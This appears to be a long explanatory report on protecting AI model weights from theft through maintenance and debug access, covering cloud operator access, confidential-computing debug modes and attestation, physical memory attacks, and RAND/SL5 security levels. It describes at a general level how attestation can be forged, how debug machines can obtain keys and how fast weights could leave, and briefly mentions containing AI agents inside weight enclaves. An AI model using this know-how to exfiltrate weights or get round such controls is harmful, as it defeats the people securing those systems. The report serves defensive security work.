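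Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July. Microsoft fixed it worldwide by 17 July, added further restrictions on 6 August and published it as CVE-2025-55241 on 4 September. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) records a severity of 10 out of 10. Microsoft told The Stack that it was speeding up its retirement of the old protocol and had found no evidence of abuse. Customers cannot confirm this themselves, because they had no logs of reads.

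Microsoft told customers in a brief notice that they didn't need to do anything, and SecurityWeek criticised the notice for disguising the scale of the danger. The criticism is fair, but the notice was better than nothing. Cloud providers often publish nothing about flaws they can fix themselves, a practice the review board had asked them to stop.

### Removing operator access

One solution is to build servers that the provider's own staff can't log in to. AWS says it has done this with Nitro, the design behind its modern servers, including those with GPUs. AWS described the design in a 2022 white paper, *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System*.

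Nitro moves the work of managing a server onto separate cards with their own processors. The cards handle networking and storage, and one controls the server and acts as its root of trust. A small hypervisor divides up the main processor's time and memory and does little else. None of these parts has a way to log in, even for emergencies. Staff can send only a fixed set of commands through administrative interfaces, which check the sender's identity and permissions and log each request. According to AWS, none of the commands can read a customer's memory.

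A security chip on the motherboard also prevents the main processor from changing the server's firmware. This matters on bare-metal servers, where the customer controls that processor. The chip blocks the kind of change that persisted on IBM's servers, and it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to clean the machine.

AWS paid the security company NCC Group to review the design, and NCC Group published its report in 2023. The reviewers found no gaps in the design that would undermine a set of specific claims, including that no AWS employee can log in to a host and that no administrative interface can read customer content there. AWS then wrote the commitment into its service terms. The review is better evidence than most providers offer, but it covers the design as it stood in late 2022 and can't show that each server today matches that design.

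AWS can still change the software on these servers, and must do so to fix flaws. NCC Group reviewed the claim that hosts run only tested, signed software delivered by an authorised deployment service. Customers therefore depend on AWS's release process, where a malicious change would have to get past reviewers and tests. This means trusting far fewer people and systems than if a support department had logins. Apple makes a similar promise for its own AI servers, ruling out privileged access while they are running.

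Nitro does not limit what the customer's own administrators can do. Someone who steals their credentials can still use the control plane to copy disks, or to open a serial console if the customer has enabled serial access.

### Controlling access with approvals and records

The other approach keeps human access but puts conditions on it. An engineer who needs to work on a sensitive system requests specific rights and gives a reason, and a second person approves the request. The rights expire after a few hours. Software records the session and alerts people who were not involved. Some plans for protecting model weights use the same two-person rule.

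Time limits are the least expensive of these controls. An administrator with permanent rights holds them for all 8,760 hours of the year. If she requests them 20 times a year for four hours each time, she holds them for 80 hours, less than 1% of the year. Time limits help less against an intruder who already controls her laptop and can wait for the next approval.

Two-person approval depends on what the approver knows about the request. An approver who receives 30 requests a day will soon approve them without reading. According to Mandiant, UNC3944 joined the channels its victims were using to respond to the attack, so a request in the company chat may come from the attacker. Approvers should call the engineer on a known number or use a system with its own strong login.

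That system becomes a target too. Mandiant found that UNC3944 often gained higher privileges by attacking password managers and the systems that control administrator access. A company that adds such a system has to protect it at least as well as anything the system gives access to.

Recordings deter employees and help investigators, but they don't stop a theft in progress. They may also capture passwords or keys shown on the screen, so they need their own protection. Alerts can stop a theft if somebody acts on them. The State Department's alert rule had produced false alarms before June 2023, but its staff still investigated the alert it produced that month.

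Some providers let customers approve or reject a support engineer's request to see their data, as Microsoft does for Azure with Customer Lockbox. Microsoft exempts emergencies such as a major outage in its documentation, but says that these rarely require access to customer data. Customers who want to rely on Lockbox should ask whether they would be told about such access afterwards.

The table compares how well the two answers would have worked in the five cases.

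| Case | Removing operator access | Approvals, time limits, recording and alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware on IBM's rented servers | Helps only if customers can't change firmware either, as on Nitro | No help, because a customer made the change |
| OMI | No help, because the agent ran inside customers' machines | No help, because the flaws bypassed the normal permission checks |
| UNC3944 and serial consoles | No help, because the attackers used customers' accounts | Good protection, if the company applies the controls to consoles |
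| Storm-0558 | Might have helped if the key left through debugging | Might have helped if the rules covered diagnostic files |
| Entra's internal tokens | No help unless the provider also restricts its services | No help, because the tokens bypassed customers' rules |

Neither answer works very well, because both limit what people can do, while the problem with OMI and the Entra tokens was software with too much power. A provider that bars its engineers from customer data should also ask which of its services can act for a customer, for how long, and what record they leave. A company can also combine the two answers by renting servers that the provider's staff can't enter and requiring two people to approve its own administrators' access.

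### The cost during an outage

When something goes wrong on a server that nobody can log in to, engineers can't inspect it, so they usually move the customer to another machine and lose whatever was in memory. This is affordable for a training run. If a run on 10,000 GPUs saves its progress every hour, it loses about half an hour of work on average when a server fails, or 5,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $10,000, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars a leading model may cost to train.

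A fault that appears on every server is harder to deal with, because moving the workload to another server doesn't help. Engineers have to reproduce the fault on test machines that hold no customer data, which may take days if it appears only under a real workload. The provider can prepare by building detailed health measurements into the server, but it has to choose them carefully, since a diagnostic report that includes memory would bring back the problem that Microsoft described in 2023.

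Approval rules fail differently, because an outage may take down the systems they depend on. Facebook's network was unreachable from the internet for about six hours in October 2021, and the company later said its physical and system security had slowed the engineers it sent to its data centres. Cloudflare had a similar problem in its two 2025 outages.

The number of approvers also matters. If a company has only two, both must approve, and each answers promptly 90% of the time, an engineer gets quick approval 81% of the time. With five approvers, any two of whom are enough, this rises to about 99.95%, but a thief has ten possible pairs to deceive instead of one. These figures hold only if approvers are unavailable for unrelated reasons. If the paging system has failed, none of the five will answer.

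A company guarding model weights can reduce the conflict by separating the power to restore a service from the power to read data. In most outages, engineers need to restart machines, reverse a bad update or redirect traffic, none of which requires access to the weights. Emergency accounts could get permission for these tasks immediately, with an alert, while access to disks and keys would still require two people. The two-person rule would then delay only the rare repairs that involve the weights.

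The emergency accounts also have to work when the main identity system fails, so their login should not depend on it, and staff should test them regularly. Since late 2024 Microsoft has required a second login factor on its administration pages, even for emergency accounts, so a password in a safe is no longer enough. Two hardware keys kept in separate safes are a good replacement.

### What an AI developer renting GPUs can check

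A developer can check its own side fairly thoroughly. It can list everyone who has control-plane rights, see which management agents are running on its machines, and turn off serial consoles it doesn't need. It should then test the alerts by having someone open a console or sign in with an emergency account, to see who responds and how quickly. Because a crash dump from a server running a model may contain the weights, the developer can also stop its machines from saving dumps, or encrypt them with a key that the provider doesn't hold.

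The provider's side is harder to check.

| Provider's claim | What the developer can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can't log in to the servers | Contract terms, outside reviews, how recent they are | That the servers match the reviewed design |
| Staff access needs approval | Whether requests arrive, and whether logs of provider access exist | That the logs are complete, especially in emergencies |
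| Controllers get fresh firmware between customers | Leftover logs or accounts, if the developer can see the BMC | That the new firmware really replaced the old |
| The server runs approved software | A signed attestation report | The provider or chip maker that signs it, and anything the report leaves out |
| Nobody has exploited a flaw | The developer's own logs | Everything that happened in the provider's internal systems |

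A clean result in the third row proves little, because a controller with no leftover accounts can still have altered firmware, as IBM's server did. But an old log is good evidence that the cleaning is incomplete.

Logs of the provider's own access are worth insisting on. The review board recommended logging every access to customers' business data, including the provider's, keeping the logs for at least six months, and giving them to customers for free. Google sells Access Transparency, which records many of its employees' actions on customer content. A developer choosing between providers could ask each for a sample log entry, which should give the reason for the access as well as the time.

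Smaller companies that rent out GPUs may have no outside review and no such logs. Lava's 2026 scan found controllers at one of these companies that still used passwords in the factory format. A developer that rents from such a company should ask who can reach the BMCs, who can copy disks and where diagnostic files go. If the company can't answer, the developer can still use its GPUs for work that doesn't involve the developer's most valuable weights.

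## Debug modes in confidential computing for AI, 2020 to 2026

A developer that rents GPUs has to trust many of its provider's promises about maintenance. Confidential computing aims to make some of those promises unnecessary by preventing staff who repair a server from reading what the customer runs on it.

To protect model weights this way, the developer encrypts them and keeps the key on a key server that the provider doesn't control. When a virtual machine starts on the rented hardware, the processor encrypts the machine's memory and records a measurement, a hash of the software it loads. The virtual machine then sends the key server an attestation report containing the measurement. If the report is satisfactory, the key server sends back the key, encrypted so that only that virtual machine can decrypt it. An administrator who copies the disk, or copies the memory from outside the virtual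 machine, gets only encrypted weights.

Engineers still need to find out why programs crash or run slowly, so the same hardware has official debug modes that remove much of this protection. A verifier can detect these modes from the attestation evidence, but the weights are safe only if the key server checks that evidence.

### Protected processors

AMD and Intel published the designs of SEV-SNP and TDX, their technologies for protecting virtual machines, in 2020. AWS launched Nitro Enclaves that October.

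Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system for running AI on private messages and explains how AMD's SEV-SNP works. A small security processor in the chip creates a separate memory encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. Other checks stop the hypervisor from replaying, moving or corrupting the virtual machine's memory. The security processor signs attestation reports with a key that depends on a secret in the chip and the versions of its firmware. A hostile hypervisor can still refuse to run the virtual machine, and AMD does not promise protection against some attacks that infer secrets from how programs share hardware.

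Intel's TDX relies more on software. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a special module runs in its own isolated range of memory and manages the protected virtual machines. The module is complex and has had serious bugs. Intel and Microsoft's review of TDX 1.5 examined 29 possible attacks and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of them defeated TDX's main purpose, because an attacker could forge attestation data or take over the module. A key server can't detect a good forgery by checking the attestation data more closely, so it must also require versions that contain the fixes.

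A Nitro Enclave is a small, separate virtual machine that a customer creates from part of one of its existing virtual machines. It has no permanent storage, no outside network connection and no login, which keeps out both the customer's administrators and Amazon's. Enclaves can't use GPUs, so a company might run its key server in one but would run a large model elsewhere.

### Protected GPUs

While a model is running, its weights are mostly in GPU memory, which these processor designs did not protect. NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on a GPU in 2023, with the H100.

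In Meta's description of how it uses this feature, the GPU runs only NVIDIA-signed firmware and records the versions. The virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU and compares it with NVIDIA's reference values and with the versions Meta has installed. If anything differs, the virtual machine shuts down. Otherwise it opens an encrypted channel to the GPU. The GPU also locks its JTAG port and performance counters, since both could expose data.

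NVIDIA's driver tracks whether the GPU has passed attestation. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, if someone clears that status afterward, the driver won't load until the whole virtual machine is reset.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the GPU controls which programs may read its memory but leaves the contents, including the model's weights, unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow every calculation too much. Meta considers this memory hard to attack physically because it is very fast and shares a package with the GPU. In the H100's generation, Hopper, the links between GPUs also carry unencrypted data, which matters for any model too big for one GPU. The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt those links.

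NVIDIA has gradually extended confidential computing to more kinds of server. It added a protected mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs, and a later release let several protected virtual machines share a server, each with its own GPU. In January 2026 the company announced that its Vera Rubin systems would extend protection across a rack of 72 GPUs.

Jain and colleagues put the delay added by confidential computing at about 10–20%, and write that most inference (running finished models) still happens without it. Google Cloud, which sells protected GPU machines, describes the effect on performance as minimal. Jain and colleagues are promoting their own software defence, so neither source is neutral, and the actual slowdown probably depends on the workload. An operator that turns protection off to save time also loses the evidence its key server needs.

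A GPU's protection also depends on the host processor. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) that Blackwell relies on the processor's protected environment to isolate the GPU's memory. A key server therefore needs good evidence about both, and enabling debugging on either one can expose the weights.

### What the debug modes allow

| Technology | What someone outside can do in debug mode | How a verifier can tell |
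|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Read the virtual machine's private memory and processor state | The report includes a debug setting |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Have the security processor decrypt the virtual machine's memory | The report includes a policy that permits debugging |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Read the enclave's console from the customer's main virtual machine | The report's software measurements are all zeros |
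| NVIDIA H100 | Use profiling tools, with the usual protections off | NVIDIA's attestation results include the debug status |

According to *x86/tdx* (2021), a proposed change to the Linux kernel, a TDX machine with debugging on is "by nature, untrusted". Anyone who receives the machine's attestation report can see whether debugging is on. The documentation for QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, lists support for TDX debug mode as future work. A key server should still check for this mode, because an attacker can use software other than QEMU.

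NVIDIA's H100 has an ordinary mode, a protected mode and a developer mode. The protected mode disables the performance counters that engineers use to diagnose slow programs, so they need the developer mode for that work. *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* explains that the driver follows the same paths in developer mode as in protected mode, but with the protections off. This makes tests in developer mode realistic, but it also lets a model run normally there without anyone noticing that its weights are exposed.

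Engineers have to enable any of these debug modes before the virtual machine, enclave or GPU starts work, so nobody can switch one on after the model weights have arrived. This is better than a debug port that can be opened on a running chip, because the key server can withhold the keys before the weights are exposed.

### A key server receives two reports

Suppose a developer's key server holds the key to a set of encrypted weights. Two virtual machines, A and B, request the key from rented AMD servers, each with an H100. To investigate a crash, an engineer had started B with debugging allowed, then connected it to the production key server by mistake.

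| Field | Machine A | Machine B | Reason for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Valid | Valid | A genuine AMD processor produced the report |
| Random number from the key server | Matches | Matches | Nobody is reusing an old report |
| Hash of the machine's public key | Matches | Matches | Only this machine can open the reply |
| Software measurement | Approved | Approved | The machine started the expected software |
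| Firmware version | Current | Current | The processor has the latest security fixes |
| GPU evidence | Protected mode | Protected mode | The GPU is genuine and its protections are on |
| Debug permission | Off | On | Nobody outside can read the machine's memory |
| Decision | Release the key | Refuse | |

Machine B passes six of the seven checks. Its software measurement is correct because it runs the same software as machine A and AMD reports the debug permission separately. A key server that checked only the signature and the software would send the key to both machines. The provider's staff could then read the key and the weights from machine B's memory.

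The engineer can't fix machine B by turning debugging off while it runs. She has to start a new virtual machine, or continue her investigation with a test model that has a different key. Keeping test keys on a separate server would make the original mistake harmless.

AWS's design tolerates more mistakes in verification. A debug enclave reports zeros as its measurements, so a key server that checks only for the approved software's measurements will refuse it. The design doesn't help if the key server checks only the signature.

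Real verifiers do miss checks. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security company found 28 problems in Meta's system before launch, eight of them serious. The system loaded some settings after taking its measurement, so a malicious insider could have changed what ran without changing the attestation report. The measurement also left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system, which could have let a hostile hypervisor reach protected memory.

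Two other problems correspond to rows in the example. Meta's verifier accepted the version the firmware reported without checking it against AMD's signed certificate. The reports also contained nothing unique to each connection, so someone who compromised one server once could have reused its report indefinitely. Meta fixed all four. Of the 28 problems, it fixed 16 completely and four partly, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones unfixed.

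Trail of Bits recommends testing what happens when components misbehave. The owner of a key server could do this by regularly sending it reports with one wrong field each, including one with debugging on, and checking that it rejects them all. Anyone who can edit the list of acceptable reports can allow a debug machine, so a second person should have to approve each change.

### Apple's rule against privileged access

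In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which runs AI requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. PCC is meant to protect users' data, and Apple owns both the model and the original servers, so the threat differs from weight theft. But under an unusually strict maintenance rule, Apple's engineers get no privileged access to a running server, even in an outage.

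Apple argues in *Private Cloud Compute* that even well-designed emergency access is very hard to limit while someone is using it. An administrator backing up a server during an outage might accidentally copy user data, and criminals try to steal administrators' credentials to gain the same access.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers have no remote shell or interactive debugger, and nobody can enable Developer Mode, which Apple's other devices use for testing software. The servers can't load additional code while running. Engineers receive only logs and measurements whose form Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. Each restart creates new disk keys, so data stored on the disk before the restart becomes unreadable.

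The user's device acts as the verifier. Apple publishes measurements of all Private Cloud Compute (PCC) software in a public log that it can't alter undetected, and the device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software appears there. Devices would therefore refuse to use a version with debugging tools unless Apple listed it in the log, where outside researchers could find it. Apple also committed to publishing the software itself within 90 days.

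Ernst & Young's examination of Apple's controls over preparing PCC servers covered the year to April 2026, according to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026). However, Belfiore (2026) reported in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private* that the researcher Drinor Selmanaj received $150,000 for finding a flaw in a PCC start-up check.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel TDX and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. The ban on privileged access still applies there, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple uses other safeguards besides confidential computing to enforce the ban, which also covers the host's firmware and operating system. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built open-source host software so that outsiders could inspect it.

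This is a harder test of the rule because another company's staff now maintain the machines. Apple said it would introduce the full protections gradually during a summer preview. It also plans to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, so users' devices must be able to distinguish those servers from the ones that handle real requests.

### How Google and Meta changed the rule

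Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) similarly promises that no person can access user data on Google's service, even in a break-glass emergency. The servers have no shell, and Google gives them working credentials only after they pass attestation.

Google gives administrators broader rights, which cover repairs, while a server is loading the service, and replaces them with stricter ones once the service is running, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from NCC Group. According to Google, returning to the repair state requires a fresh installation, so staff can't use that state to reach data already on the server. The reviewers found the rules appropriate but did not examine how Google enforces them.

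The reviewers also looked at crash dumps. Google showed them that deliberately crashing each of the three main programs produced no copy of that program's memory. The crash tool showed developers the programs' error messages, which could have contained user data. Google replied that its software removes such data from the messages and that automated tests check this. The reviewers found settings that allowed a remote dump from the program that runs the model, although Google said these collected only information about the crash.

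Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google protects users well against malicious employees, but that Google as a whole could still expose their data if it chose to, because it builds the AI chips and controls the system that authorises servers. This may be acceptable to a company protecting its own weights, which usually fears individual insiders more than its own board. Users have had more to lose since September 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced storage that keeps information between requests.

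Meta also bans shells and consoles on its production virtual machines, but gives engineers a remote diagnostics service. The service offers a small set of fixed operations and limits how often engineers can use some of them. It omits parts of crash reports that might contain user data. Researchers can inspect what the service allows because its code is part of the attested software.

Meta's rule for logs is a good compromise. A virtual machine can send unrestricted logs while it is starting, before it creates the key that secures users' connections. After that, it can send only approved log messages and can't return to the start-up phase. Engineers can use the unrestricted logs to investigate many start-up faults because no user data has arrived yet.

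Limiting how much diagnostic data can leave the system protects model weights especially well because they are so large. At one megabyte a minute, copying one terabyte of weights would take nearly two years. The encryption key is small enough that it could leave in a single log message, so engineers need to make sure it never appears in the logs.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that required attaching a device to a server's memory. Battering RAM used about $50 of parts and broke the older Intel SGX protection and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap extracted an attestation key from an SGX server for under $1,000. TEE.fail cost a similar amount and extended such attacks to newer DDR5 memory, affecting TDX and SEV-SNP. TEE.fail also showed that forging the processor's evidence could undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection. Intel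 and AMD replied that such physical attacks were outside their threat models, and AMD planned no fix.

A stolen attestation key can do more damage than one exposed server, because the thief can sign reports for a machine with no protection and make them show debugging as off.

### Physical access and repair staff

Intel and AMD have practical reasons for excluding physical attacks from their threat models. Stronger protection against tampering would require more checks as data moves in and out of memory, which would reduce speed and capacity. Data centres already have guards, locked rooms and cameras, so the companies can argue that such attacks are the operator's responsibility.

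Many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. Google cites its physical security as a reason attackers can't enter its data centres, but a dishonest technician with a repair order would get past those controls. Meta lists anyone with physical access among the people a protected environment may need to exclude, while acknowledging that defending against them is difficult.

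Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might compromise a PCC server and extract the data it is processing. It hides users' identities from the systems that choose servers, so the attacker can't direct a particular person's requests to the compromised one. This protects users much better than it would protect model weights. Every server running a model needs a copy of the weights, or a share of them if the model is spread across several servers, and all copies are equally useful to a thief.

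Operators can at least limit which processors their systems accept. Trail of Bits found that Meta needed such a control, and Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised hosts in an outside log, so a key stolen from a processor elsewhere should be useless. Apple keeps a similar ledger of its hardware in Google's data centres. For parts that could leak user data, it also requires evidence from at least two roots of trust made by different companies, so stealing one company's keys isn't enough.

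A technician who tampers with an authorised server is harder to stop, because that server is on the list. The operator could remove a server from the list whenever someone opens its case, and restore it only after a second person has inspected it. Apple already does something like this with new servers, taking detailed images of the components before it seals the case and activates a tamper switch, then checking each server again on arrival while an outside observer monitors. Repeating those checks after every repair would be slow, but the delay seems worthwhile for servers that hold valuable weights.

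Chip makers can reasonably exclude physical attacks from a product's guarantees if they tell customers clearly, but a data centre's security plan has to cover them because repair staff need physical access to the servers.

### The dispute over disabling chips remotely

Some American politicians want to use functions inside AI chips to enforce export controls. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a version in the House of Representatives. The act would require exported advanced chips to be able to verify their location, and would require sellers to report chips that had been diverted. Foster had also proposed preventing chips from starting up without a proper licence.

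Supporters of location checks argue that export controls depend too much on paperwork. A buyer can name an approved destination and then resell the chips, and American officials have few ways to find out. Checking where chips are after a sale would reveal some of this smuggling, and might let the government approve more exports to countries it now considers risky.

China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips. In August, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a permanent disabling function would give hackers and hostile governments something to attack. He contrasted it with owner-controlled tools for finding or wiping a lost phone.

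NVIDIA had a commercial reason to object because it wanted to keep selling to China, but its argument against remote disabling is still strong. A remote disabling function would be a maintenance path into every chip that had it, and anyone who stole its signing keys might shut down computers in hospitals as well as those used by smugglers. A mistaken command could cause an outage like CrowdStrike's, and staff might not be able to reverse it by hand.

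The argument is weaker against location checks, which don't require the ability to turn a chip off. In December 2025 NVIDIA said it had developed optional software that could help customers locate their GPUs using the chips' confidential computing features. The remaining disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the government should require such checks and whether anyone but the owner should be able to disable a chip.

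Neither function would do much to contain a model, because a thief can run copied weights on other chips. Supporters of the Chip Security Act will have to reintroduce it if it has not become law when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

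## Maintenance access in plans to protect model weights, 2024 to 2026

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run them on their own chips, so a company has to stop copies from leaving its systems. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 30 experts to describe how thieves might copy the weights and what would stop them. It lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, and attackers have already used most of the 38 against other targets.

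### Maintenance in RAND's list of attacks

Maintenance access appears in at least five of RAND's nine categories, though it has no category of its own. RAND was especially worried about emergency access. Experts told it that even in systems with several layers of encryption and access control, a few people in operations or the legal department may be able to reach every relevant key. Their accounts bypass many of the other defences, and some of the account holders know little about technology.

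A thief could get into the server room by posing as a repairer, a cleaner or anyone else whose work gives them access to it. RAND cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed keyloggers, which record what people type. RAND also lists management systems as less secure ways of logging in. Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left the consoles that manage their computer clusters open to the internet without a password.

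RAND warns that an attacker may disrupt a vital service so that staff, in a hurry to restore it, connect debugging equipment to an isolated network. Isolation also fails by accident. One expert told RAND that classified networks had about 300 unintended communications a year.

### Maintenance rules at each security level

RAND's five levels match protections to attackers. Each level includes all the rules below it.

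| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rules that affect maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log for sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guarded data centres, with a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; permissions expire; no outside service has access to the weights |
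| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Nobody, alone or in a pair, can reach the hardware holding the weights without further approval; phones, laptops and USB sticks stay away; so do third parties |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision for everyone; regular device inspections; no alternative way to recover a key; no outside debugging equipment, even in an outage |

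RAND's threat model includes insiders only from SL3, so a company at SL2 has no plan for a dishonest technician. At SL3, RAND also suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and no more than 50 should have direct access to them on an isolated network.

The SL5 rules make maintenance much less convenient. Without a way to recover lost keys, an operator must keep other copies of the weights or risk losing them. Staff may also have to leave an important service down because they can't connect diagnostic equipment. These restrictions are harsh, but they follow from the attack on isolated networks, because attackers have a reason to cause an emergency if staff can suspend a rule during one.

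### The SL5 Task Force's draft

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started work in March 2025, wants leading AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of its draft standard, which came out in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Under the draft, all work on the most sensitive models takes place on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves.

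Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and the draft bans interactive coding environments there. When a training run stalls, an engineer would normally log in and write a few lines of code to find out why. In a weight enclave, she would have to use a diagnostic tool that had already been tested and signed, or wait for a new one to pass. A company would therefore want to build a good set of signed tools in advance. The same rule helps contain AI agents, which can write and run experiments with few privileges elsewhere on the network, but not inside the enclave.

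The AI accelerators in an enclave (GPUs and similar chips) must reject any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, even if an intruder fully controls the host server. They must also block the host from reading memory that holds sensitive data, in a way the host can't override. The accelerator receives encrypted data, blocks the host's access before decrypting it, and encrypts the results before restoring access. Someone who took over the server through its BMC would see only encrypted data.

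NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still require trust in the host processor, but Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't.

The draft's firmware rule doesn't require accelerators to reject old versions with known flaws. The draft also has no rule on debug modes, though it requires accelerators to attest their configuration, which should reveal any debug mode in use. Buyers should ask for both protections early. Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to negotiate with manufacturers while a chip is still being designed, because hardware security features take years to develop.

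Two people must approve the most sensitive commands, especially those involving weights or their keys. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must hold the highest of five personnel clearances. Each company decides which other commands need two people. Firmware updates, debug sessions and changes to the management network should be among them, because they can undo the protections around the weights.

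At least two authorised people must always be present in the secure area. Anyone without the highest clearance, including a manufacturer's repair engineer, needs a constant escort who has it, and staff must log everything the visitor does. This is looser than RAND's SL4, which keeps third parties away completely. It is probably more realistic, since an AI company may need the manufacturer's help with its newest servers, but it works only if the escort understands what the engineer is doing.

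### NIST's Maintenance controls

NIST's control requiring competent supervision is in the Maintenance family, which the draft leaves out. The draft adds instructions to selected parts of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. It covers ten families, including access control, personnel security and supply chains. When Thiergart and colleagues updated the draft in June 2026, it was still version 0.1 and still had ten families.

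FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, lists 28 controls and enhancements in the Maintenance family on its page *Maintenance (MA)*. The table shows five of the main controls and what an AI company would still have to decide about each.

| Control | What NIST requires | What an AI company would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| MA-2, controlled maintenance | Check that security controls still work after a repair; remove sensitive data before equipment leaves | What a repaired server must prove before it receives weights again |
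| MA-3, maintenance tools | Approve, control and monitor tools, and review old approvals | Whether debug tokens and diagnostic software count as tools |
| MA-4, remote maintenance | Approve and monitor sessions, use strong authentication, keep records | Whether the rules cover every BMC session, even one from the next room |
| MA-5, maintenance personnel | Keep a list of authorised people and supervise the others | Who understands the hardware well enough to supervise |
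| MA-7, field maintenance | Restrict or ban repairs on site | Which repairs may take place beside the weights |

MA-2 requires a check after a repair, which the rules for remote maintenance do not. MA-3 applies to tools that staff use specifically for diagnosis and repair and that aren't part of the system itself (CSF Tools, *MA-3*). A visiting engineer's laptop is one example.

MA-5 requires supervisors to have technical competence as well as the right access permissions, according to FedRAMP's *Maintenance Personnel*, whereas the draft's escorts need only the clearance. NIST also recognises that manufacturers' staff sometimes need privileged access with little or no notice. Organisations may then issue temporary credentials that work once or for a very short time, according to Open Security Architecture's copy of the guidance.

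Open Security Architecture's *MA-07 Field Maintenance* explains that MA-7 exists because repairs on site may be less rigorous than those in a specialised workshop. Choosing where to repair hardware that holds model weights is difficult, because sending a part away means fewer outsiders in the room but may give others access to any data still on the part.

The omission doesn't make maintenance rules optional at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues call the draft a partial overlay, limited to measures that need years of preparation. They plan to build the complete version on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. That level incorporates existing baselines, which are standard sets of NIST controls. CSF Tools' *MA* shows that NIST's baseline for high-risk systems includes the controls on maintenance tools and remote maintenance.

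Under inherited rules, each company would still make the decisions in the table's last column. NIST does not include MA-7 in any of its standard baselines, so a company may have to add it deliberately. Some maintenance features, such as circuits that erase secrets before debugging, take years to prepare, which is a good reason to cover them in the next draft.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

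The draft also limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should hold even if thieves control the software and nobody has noticed them.

If the weights have size *S* and all the outgoing links together can carry at most *R* bytes a second, copying the weights takes at least *S* ÷ *R* seconds. The draft doesn't set a value for *R*. RAND suggested that at SL4 all links together should carry no more than about 5% of the weights' size in a year. It suggested a limit of 1% for one kind of SL3 system, in which researchers can run any code on the weights.

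| Total outgoing rate | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10 kB per second | 3 years | 116 days |
| 1.6 kB per second (5% of 1 TB a year) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 0.3 kB per second (1% of 1 TB a year) | 100 years | 10 years |

The last column is the safer guide for a one-terabyte model. Thieves can store each weight less precisely and still have a model that works fairly well, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size.

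These times hold only if *R* includes every link. Suppose an operator limits the workload network to 10 kB per second but forgets an ordinary one-gigabit link on the management network. A terabyte could then leave in a little over two hours instead of three years. The same limit needs to cover BMCs, serial consoles and log collectors.

Routine monitoring could use up the whole allowance. If 1,250 servers each sent out 100 bytes of health data a second, the total would be 125 kB a second, enough to carry a terabyte in about 93 days. The operator would have to collect this data inside the enclave and send out only a summary.

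RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive 1 GB of output a month, with a limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. If all 50 researchers used their full quotas, they would take out 600 GB a year, equal to 60% of the size of a one-terabyte model. The combined output therefore needs its own limit, even if each person's quota looks reasonable.

The draft requires larger transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted drives, which network limits do not cover. A technician who takes away a failed drive can also carry out a lot of data very quickly. Operators therefore need to track drives as carefully as network connections. They also have to protect the encryption keys separately, since none of these limits would stop a key from getting out.

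### RAND's inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities built only to run trained models. Every data link is easier to count in a facility with a single purpose. The design divides each facility into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction. Designers include only the features needed for the job and use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components.

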